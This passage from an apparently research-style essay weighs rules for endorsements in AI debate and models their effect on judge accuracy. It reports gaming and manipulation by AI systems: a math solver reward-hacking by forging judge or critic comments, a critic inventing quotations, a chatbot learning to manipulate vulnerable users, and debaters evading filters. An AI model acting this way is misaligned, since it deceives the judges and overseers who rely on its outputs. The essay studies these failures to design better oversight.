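Elections give conflicting evidence on how much people seek out information that the ballot omits. Ohio's judicial candidates ran in party primaries even when the final ballot had no party labels, and in the years that Reece and Thompson examined, Cleveland's main newspaper mentioned a candidate's party in every one of its 27 endorsements. Adding labels to the ballot still had a large effect, so many voters evidently hadn't picked up information that was easy to find. However, Bonneau and Cann's *Nonpartisan election formats do not affect voting behaviors* found no significant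 difference between ballots with and without labels in a laboratory experiment and a national survey.

A likely reason is that their participants had more information. Kirkland and Coppock describe an experiment by Bonneau and Cann in which people read about each candidate's views, such as support for the death penalty or same-sex marriage, and could infer the party from those. A debate is more like that experiment than like a bare ballot, because the judge reads a page of arguments about liberty, health or taxes.

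Judges can also guess wrong. In 2004, Barbara Jackson, a Republican, ran against Alan Thornburg, a Democrat, for a seat on North Carolina's Court of Appeals. The ballot didn't list their parties. Jackson did unusually well in Democratic areas and Thornburg in Republican ones. Reece and Thompson suspect that voters assumed the woman was the Democrat, since women are more often Democrats than men are. They saw similar results in other nonpartisan races between Republican women and Democratic men, but not when the ballot named the parties.

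Suppose that naming the doctors shifts verdicts by 15 points. When a filter removes the name, 60% of judges guess who supports the charge, and a guess influences them as much as the name would. If 80% of the guesses are right and the rest put the doctors on the wrong side, the filter reduces the net shift from 15 points to 0.6 × (0.8 − 0.2) × 15, or 5.4 points. However, 12% of judges now think the doctors support the side that the doctors oppose.

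AI judges may also have learned about the real endorsers of a well-known proposal during training. A designer can check for this by asking the judge, after its verdict, to guess who supports each side, and comparing its accuracy with chance.

### Removing names from an AI debate

The closest experiment in AI debate hid the identities of the debaters, not endorsers. *When Identity Skews Debate* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) studied a cooperative form of debate in which several AI models answer a factual question, read other models' answers and revise their own. A majority vote settles the result, so there is no separate judge. Ordinarily the prompt labels each answer as the model's own or another model's. Choi and colleagues removed those labels and put the answers in random order.

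The labels had a large effect. On medical exam questions, when a copy of Qwen2.5-32B disagreed with another copy, it adopted the other's answer 80% of the time and kept its own 19% of the time. Without labels, the figures were 51% and 49%. Removing the labels also reduced how often models gave up a right answer for a wrong one by 64% in relative terms, while corrections of wrong answers fell by only 15%. This is what one would hope for from a filter, because harmful influence fell more than useful influence.

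This was an easy test for the filter, though, because the copies were identical apart from random variation. Once the labels were removed, a model had little to help it recognise its own answer. The experiment also gives little evidence about hiding names that carry real expertise. Choi and colleagues told one model to act as a doctor and another to act as a general assistant. Removing the labels made other models a third less likely to adopt either one's answer. But the "doctor" was no more accurate on its own than the assistant, at around 80%, so the models lost no useful information when the title was hidden. A real College of Doctors presumably knows more about asthma than the debaters do.

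### The filter's mistakes

A filter misses some endorsements and deletes some text that was not an endorsement. Misses do most damage when the filter misses more endorsements on one side than on the other. Suppose it catches 95% of endorsements for the charge but only 80% of those against it, perhaps because people often refer to the Retailers' Federation as "the shops". If each side cites one endorser, the judge will see only the endorsement against the charge in 19% of debates and only the one in favour in 4%. Under free admission, the judge would at least have seen both. The designer can test for this bias by moving the same endorsements from one side to the other and checking whether the filter still catches them.

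An AI filter that rewrites sentences can unintentionally make one side's case clearer or weaker. It is safer to limit the filter to deleting text or inserting placeholders, and to let both debaters inspect the result before the judge reads it.

Even an accurate filter can't handle some arguments well. For example, a debater might predict that the charge will last because the Civic Party supports it and holds 24 of the council's 40 seats. Replacing the party's name wouldn't hide it from anyone who follows local politics, and deleting the sentence would remove the argument. The filter would have to be allowed to substitute "a majority of the council supports the charge", which keeps the point but still lets a local judge infer the party.

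Replies cause similar trouble. If the filter deletes a debater's appeal to the Motorists' Association but leaves the opponent's answer, the judge reads an attack on a claim that nobody seems to have made. If it deletes both, the opponent has used part of its word limit on text the judge never sees. The filter must also keep the sources of facts, such as the traffic forecast, because the judge needs them to decide how far to trust those facts.

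A judge also can't ask for evidence it doesn't know about. If it reads a claim about asthma with no medical body cited in support, it may conclude that no doctors agree, when the filter has removed their endorsements. The instructions should therefore tell the judge that the filter removes endorsements from both sides of every debate, so their absence isn't evidence for or against a claim. Marking each deletion would show the judge where endorsements had been, but would also encourage it to guess what they were.

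Someone other than the judge has to check what the filter removed. A designer can take a random sample of filtered debates, give the full versions to fresh copies of an AI judge, and pick out the debates where the verdict changes more than it would between repeat runs. People who know the subject can then read those debates and decide whether the filter kept a famous name from swaying the judge or hid information the judge needed.

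## What each rule rewards, and a numerical comparison

The choice of rule matters more when the judge's verdicts also train the debaters. If a council uses a debate only to settle one question, a judge who trusts doctors slightly too much will occasionally get the answer wrong. In training, the same mistake affects what the debaters write in every later debate.

### How a small error becomes a habit

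Suppose that debaters who name a medical body win 53% of debates against debaters who don't, whatever the merits of the case. Nobody would notice this advantage in a single debate. But training makes winning styles more common, and in a simple model each style's share grows in proportion to its win rate. If 1% of turns name a medical body when training starts, about half do after 80 rounds and 99% after 150. Random errors don't build up like this, because they don't make any style win more often.

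A habit that exploits the judge may also carry over to new questions more easily than real skill. In their 2026 training experiments, Kenton and colleagues repeated some runs with only a fifth of their mathematics problems. Learning to convince the judge carried over to new problems better than learning to solve problems did. They suggest that a judge's weaknesses may be similar on every question, while mathematical skills are more specific. Similarly, a debater can say "the doctors agree" in any debate that touches on health, but needs different traffic forecasts for each proposal.

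El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, found something similar outside debate. They trained two small language models to write campaign statements, using the preferences of simulated voters as feedback. After training, one of the models, a version of Llama 3.1, won 54.9% of contests against the same model before training. Despite instructions to stay truthful, the share of its statements that contained disinformation rose from 5.1% to 6.4%, and the share with populist rhetoric rose from 23.0% to 25.0%.

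In one example, the untrained model called a candidate a defender of the Constitution. After training, it said the candidate opposed "the radical progressive left's assault on our Constitution". Voters can tell from the new wording which camp the candidate belongs to, even though it names no endorser, so a ban on named endorsements alone would not cover it.

### Errors in unknown places

In a 2025 post on systematic human error in debate, the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) assumes that judges are wrong on at most a small fraction ε of questions, and that nobody knows which ones. Debaters trained to win can steer debates towards those questions. Suppose judges err on 1% of ordinary questions, always because they defer to a prestigious body. If trained debaters turn half of all debates into questions on which judges wrongly defer, judges will err in about half of all debates,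 even though they are no less accurate on any given question.

The post proposes a rule for a debate in which Alice argues that a statement is true and Bob argues that it is false. Bob may choose a class of questions and replace the judge's answers to them with his own, as long as the class makes up no more than a fraction ε of all questions. When both debaters have unlimited ability, Alice can win only if her case would survive errors on any such class.

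UK AISI does not discuss endorsements, but the rule could apply to them. Bob could choose questions about what the doctors' support proves and answer that it proves nothing. Alice would then have to argue for the charge without relying on the doctors. Used this way, the rule resembles a ban on endorsements that the opponent can invoke where the judge's trust in them seems misplaced.

A comment on the post makes the serious objection that Bob could use his whole allowance on the few questions that decide the case. Questions about one city's road charge are a tiny fraction of all questions, so he could overwrite every relevant answer, and Alice could never win. Another comment asks how anyone could measure ε without an answer key. The replies suggest paying larger and more expert teams to answer some questions again, or raising ε until debates stop producing useful work and then lowering it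 a little. For a value-laden question, even the expert team might disagree about whether deferring to the doctors was an error. The proposal is theoretical, and the post reports no experiment.

### What debate training corrected

The 2026 experiments give the best evidence that an opponent can keep a judge's errors from growing. Kenton and colleagues trained a model on competition-style mathematics, with a weaker, fixed model as the judge. In the baseline, the judge read each solution and decided the reward. In the debate version, a critic first attacked the solution and received whatever share of the reward the solver lost. The researchers had the correct answers but used them only to measure the results.

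The baseline solver's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell, a failure known as reward hacking. The solver learned to add comments posing as the judge or a critic, in effect forging endorsements of its own work. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its responses included such comments. Meanwhile, the judge's written evaluations shrank from 3,000 words to 500.

With debate, accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% for the baseline. Training directly on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap. This gain is small. The more useful result is that accuracy stayed near its peak as training continued, because nobody can tell when to stop training without an answer key.

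We don't know whether this would happen with value-laden questions. Kenton and colleagues warn that, without an objective answer, judges may find it much harder to tell sound reasoning from flattery or merely plausible arguments. They also told their critic to confirm correct solutions, but its reward depended on defeating the solver, and by late in training it rarely conceded. A rule about endorsements that appears only in the debaters' instructions would probably fail in the same way.

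When the researchers weakened the judge, the critic routinely invented quotations, and the judge was easily swayed. A rebuttal from the solver largely made up for the weaker judge but did not help with the normal one. Arcadia Alignment, a research group, found in 2026 that the value of a rebuttal also depends on the task. Instead of training a model, it sampled many solutions to each problem and favoured those its judge rated highly. On programming problems, stronger selection raised the win rate but lowered accuracy, and adding a critic removed this effect. Adding a rebuttal as well helped with programming and visual puzzles but made results worse with formal proofs. The study covered only 28 questions, so it is weak evidence for any particular number of turns.

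The habits the solver learns for its opening turn matter most, because Kenton and colleagues plan to use only its first answer after training. If training taught the solver to open with the College of Doctors' endorsement, a city that later asked the model for advice would get that endorsement without an opponent, clerk or referee to put it in context.

### Debaters who know their judge

Debaters can adapt to a judge even without training. In the 2025 study by Carro and colleagues, models often switched sides to suit the judge they expected, such as a vindictive man drawn to vigilante justice. When the researchers described no judge, the models rarely switched.

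The actual judge in the study was another language model, instructed to be objective and not to play the character. Models argued more persuasively for the side they had originally favoured, so the study doesn't show that switching sides helps a debater win. But training against a judge who really held the described views could reward switching, and could also reward citing that judge's party.

A designer could withhold descriptions of the judge from the debaters, but they would still learn from training what persuades the judge. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) found that a chatbot trained on simulated users' feedback learned to agree strongly with their political views. In simulated therapy conversations, it also learned to recognise gullible users and manipulate them while treating the others properly,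 even when only 2% of users were vulnerable. A few judges who always follow the Civic Party could similarly teach debaters to cite it whenever the debate contains a hint that such a judge is reading. Using AI judges to filter manipulative conversations out of the chatbot's training data helped in some settings, but in others the chatbot learned subtler manipulation.

### What debaters would learn under each rule

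Under free admission, debaters would learn to find the most impressive supporter available, whether or not its support is informative.

Under a ban with large enough penalties, debaters would learn to stop naming endorsers and to hint at endorsements in ways the referee misses. If breaking the ban forfeits the debate, opponents would also learn to report sentences that don't break it, so false reports need a penalty too.

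A disclosure rule would encourage debaters to find endorsers that look good in the clerk's table, meaning independent, expert bodies with something to lose. A judge should want such endorsers, provided the clerk can verify these qualities. If the clerk can't, debaters would learn to look for bodies whose connections are hard to trace.

Relevance challenges would push debaters towards endorsers whose records can withstand criticism. They would also teach opponents to challenge whenever this increases their expected reward. The critic in the mathematics experiments similarly learned to pick at ambiguous wording because this sometimes earned part of the reward, even though it rarely won a majority of the judge's votes. A designer could reduce an opponent's reward for each rejected challenge.

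Cue-free judging would teach debaters to drop named endorsements, but training would also favour any phrase that gets past the filter. A filter that works well at first could become steadily less effective unless the designer keeps testing it against the trained debaters and updating it.

### A model with assumed numbers

A simple model shows how these effects trade off. All its numbers are assumptions chosen for illustration, and it treats the question as having a right answer.

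The judge receives two noisy signals, one from the arguments and one from the endorsements. Positive values favour the charge. Each signal is normally distributed with a variance of 1. The argument signal has a mean of +m₁ if the charge is right and −m₁ if it is wrong, and the endorsement signal likewise has a mean of +m₂ or −m₂. The two signals vary independently around their means, and the charge is equally likely beforehand to be right or wrong.

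A well-informed judge would multiply the argument signal by m₁ and the endorsement signal by m₂, add the results, and choose the charge if the total is positive. The judge in the model multiplies the endorsement's proper weight by w, so w = 1 is correct and w = 5 means giving endorsements five times the weight they deserve. The judge's accuracy is then

accuracy = Φ((m₁² + w m₂²) / √(m₁² + w² m₂²)),

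where Φ(z) is the probability that a normal variable with mean 0 and variance 1 falls below z. The top of the fraction is how far the total lies on the correct side of zero on average, and the bottom is how much it varies. Without endorsements, accuracy is Φ(m₁).

If m₁ = 1 and m₂ = 0.5, the endorsements alone would be right 69% of the time, close to the College's 70% in earlier examples.

| What the judge sees | w | True mean of the endorsement signal when the charge is right | Accuracy |
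| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No endorsements | – | – | 84.1% |
| Informative endorsements, weighed correctly | 1 | +0.5 | 86.8% |
| Informative endorsements, heavily overweighted | 5 | +0.5 | 79.8% |
| Misleading endorsements that the judge still trusts | 1 | −0.5 | 74.9% |
| Misleading endorsements that leak through a ban in 30% of debates | 1 | −0.5 | 81.4% |

A judge who relies only on the arguments makes about 16 mistakes in 100 debates. Informative endorsements prevent about three of those mistakes if the judge weighs the endorsements correctly. If the judge gives them five times their proper weight, they add about four mistakes instead, because a weak signal often overrides a strong one.

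In the fourth row, selective citation has reversed the signal, so the wrong side usually has the more impressive supporters. The judge doesn't know this and still treats endorsements as informative, so it makes about nine more mistakes per 100 debates than it would with no endorsements. In the last row, the ban works in 70% of debates and the misleading cues still reach the judge in the other 30%, so accuracy is 0.7 × 84.1% + 0.3 × 74.9%, or 81.4%.

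When m₁ is greater than m₂, informative endorsements improve accuracy only while

w < 2m₁² / (m₁² − m₂²).

With these numbers the break-even w is 2.67. A judge who doubles the proper weight is therefore still better off with endorsements, at 85.6%.

Training can cause problems before w reaches that point. Improving the argument signal by one unit adds m₁ to the judge's total, and improving the endorsement signal by one unit adds w × m₂. Once w exceeds m₁/m₂, which is 2 here, a debater gains more from a better endorser than from an equally large improvement in its arguments. A judge with w = 2.3 would benefit from endorsements at first, but would train debaters to prioritize finding better endorsers over improving their arguments.

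### Assumptions that change the ranking

When w = 1, the ranking of the three rules reverses depending on whether endorsements are misleading or informative. With misleading endorsements, perfect removal gives the best accuracy (84.1%), followed by the leaky ban (81.4%) and free admission (74.9%). With informative endorsements, free admission is best (86.8%), followed by the leaky ban (84.9%) and perfect removal (84.1%).

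A full reversal is a strong assumption, though. If both sides can always find an impressive supporter, the signal's true mean should fall towards zero, not below it. It would become negative only if something helped the wrong side collect supporters, such as a wealthy industry that pays for them. Even if the signal doesn't reverse, a judge who still assumes a mean of 0.5 would do better without it once its true mean falls below about 0.24.

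The ban's middle ranking depends on leaked cues influencing the judge no more than open ones do. A slogan may influence the judge more, because the opponent finds it harder to answer. If the judge gives misleading slogans five times the weight that informative endorsements would deserve, accuracy in the debates with leaks is only 46.3%, and the ban averages 72.8%, below the 74.9% for free admission.

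Endorsements are more useful when arguments are weak. If m₁ is only 0.4, perhaps because the judge can't follow a technical dispute about exhaust, accuracy is 65.5% without endorsements and 71.1% with informative ones, even at w = 5. When m₂ is at least as large as m₁, informative endorsements help however much the judge overrates them.

The two signals may also be correlated, for instance if the doctors relied on the traffic study. With a correlation of 0.5, the endorsement adds no information beyond the arguments, and a judge who gives it the usual weight gets 82.8% of cases right, compared with 84.1% for a judge who ignores it.

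The model holds the quality of the arguments fixed, but endorsements take up space that debaters could use for reasons. If this reduces m₁ from 1 to 0.87, correctly weighed endorsements provide no net benefit.

### Where disclosure and challenges enter

In the model, disclosure is meant mainly to restore m₂ by correcting selective citation, and challenges are meant mainly to lower w, though in practice each could affect both. Suppose that a judge starts with w = 5 and the endorsements are misleading, that disclosure fully restores the signal, and that challenges reduce w to 2.

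| Rules in force | w | True mean of the endorsement signal when the charge is right | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Free admission | 5 | −0.5 | 46.3% |
| Disclosure only | 5 | +0.5 | 79.8% |
| Challenges only | 2 | −0.5 | 63.8% |
| Disclosure and challenges | 2 | +0.5 | 85.6% |

With these numbers, only the two rules together beat hiding endorsements, by 1.4 percentage points. Disclosure makes the bigger difference because the endorsements are misleading to begin with. If they were already informative, challenges alone would reach 85.6%.

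Nobody has measured w before and after a challenge, but Elasky and colleagues provide an indirect reason to expect some reduction. When they varied their judge's size and instructions, its scores stayed within 0.014 of each other on a scale from 0 to 1 if a critic took part. Without a critic, the scores changed with both factors. A critic can therefore make verdicts depend less on a particular judge's weaknesses, at least on programming and logic problems.

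### Combining the rules

A designer could use several rules in one procedure:

1. A filter removes endorsements, and the judge records a verdict and a probability.
2. A clerk prepares the table of endorsers, and each debater may challenge the other's endorsements before a referee.
3. The judge sees the table and the endorsements that the referee has admitted, then records a final verdict, a probability and a reason for any change.

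The table would have to omit endorsements that the referee struck, or the judge would see them anyway.

The designer also has to decide which verdict determines the debaters' reward. Rewarding the final verdict would restore the incentive to look for impressive names. Rewarding the first verdict removes most of that incentive, except where the filter misses cues, but it gives debaters no reason to help complete the table or make good challenges. A compromise is to base the main reward on the first verdict, give small separate rewards for verified entries and upheld challenges, and let the city act on the final verdict. The small rewards would need testing too, since debaters could learn to exploit them.

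A cap on how much endorsements can change the result would limit the damage from an over-trusting judge. If endorsements could move the judge's log-odds by at most 0.85, the weight of the College's support in the earlier example, a judge who starts at 55% could go no higher than 74%, however famous the endorsers are. The cap would also limit the effect of good evidence. Surprising support from the Motorists' Association, with a likelihood ratio of 5, should take the same judge to 86%.

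The last two steps are worth adding only if they are likely enough to work. In the model, they raise accuracy from 84.1% to 85.6% if disclosure and challenges succeed. If the endorsements are informative but w stays at 5, accuracy falls to 79.8%. The possible loss is about three times the gain, so the designer would need to be about 75% confident of success before acting on the final verdict.

The procedure also takes a lot of computation. A debate with four endorsers and two challenges needs a filtering step, two verdicts, a search, four checks of statements and two rulings, while free admission needs one verdict. Kenton and colleagues sampled their judge eight times per debate to smooth the reward, so a second verdict would require 16 samples in total. Testing the format takes even more computation, because each extra turn multiplies the number of possible exchanges. Arcadia Alignment's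 sampling method, with a critique and a rebuttal, took about 52,500 calls to the debater model and cost roughly $500 per question.

Human judges would have to read more and decide twice. The city could avoid some of this work by letting judges stop early in clear cases. With the cap at 0.85, endorsements can reverse a first verdict only if the judge gave it a probability between 30% and 70%. Outside that range, the judge could stop after the first step unless the city needs the exact probability.
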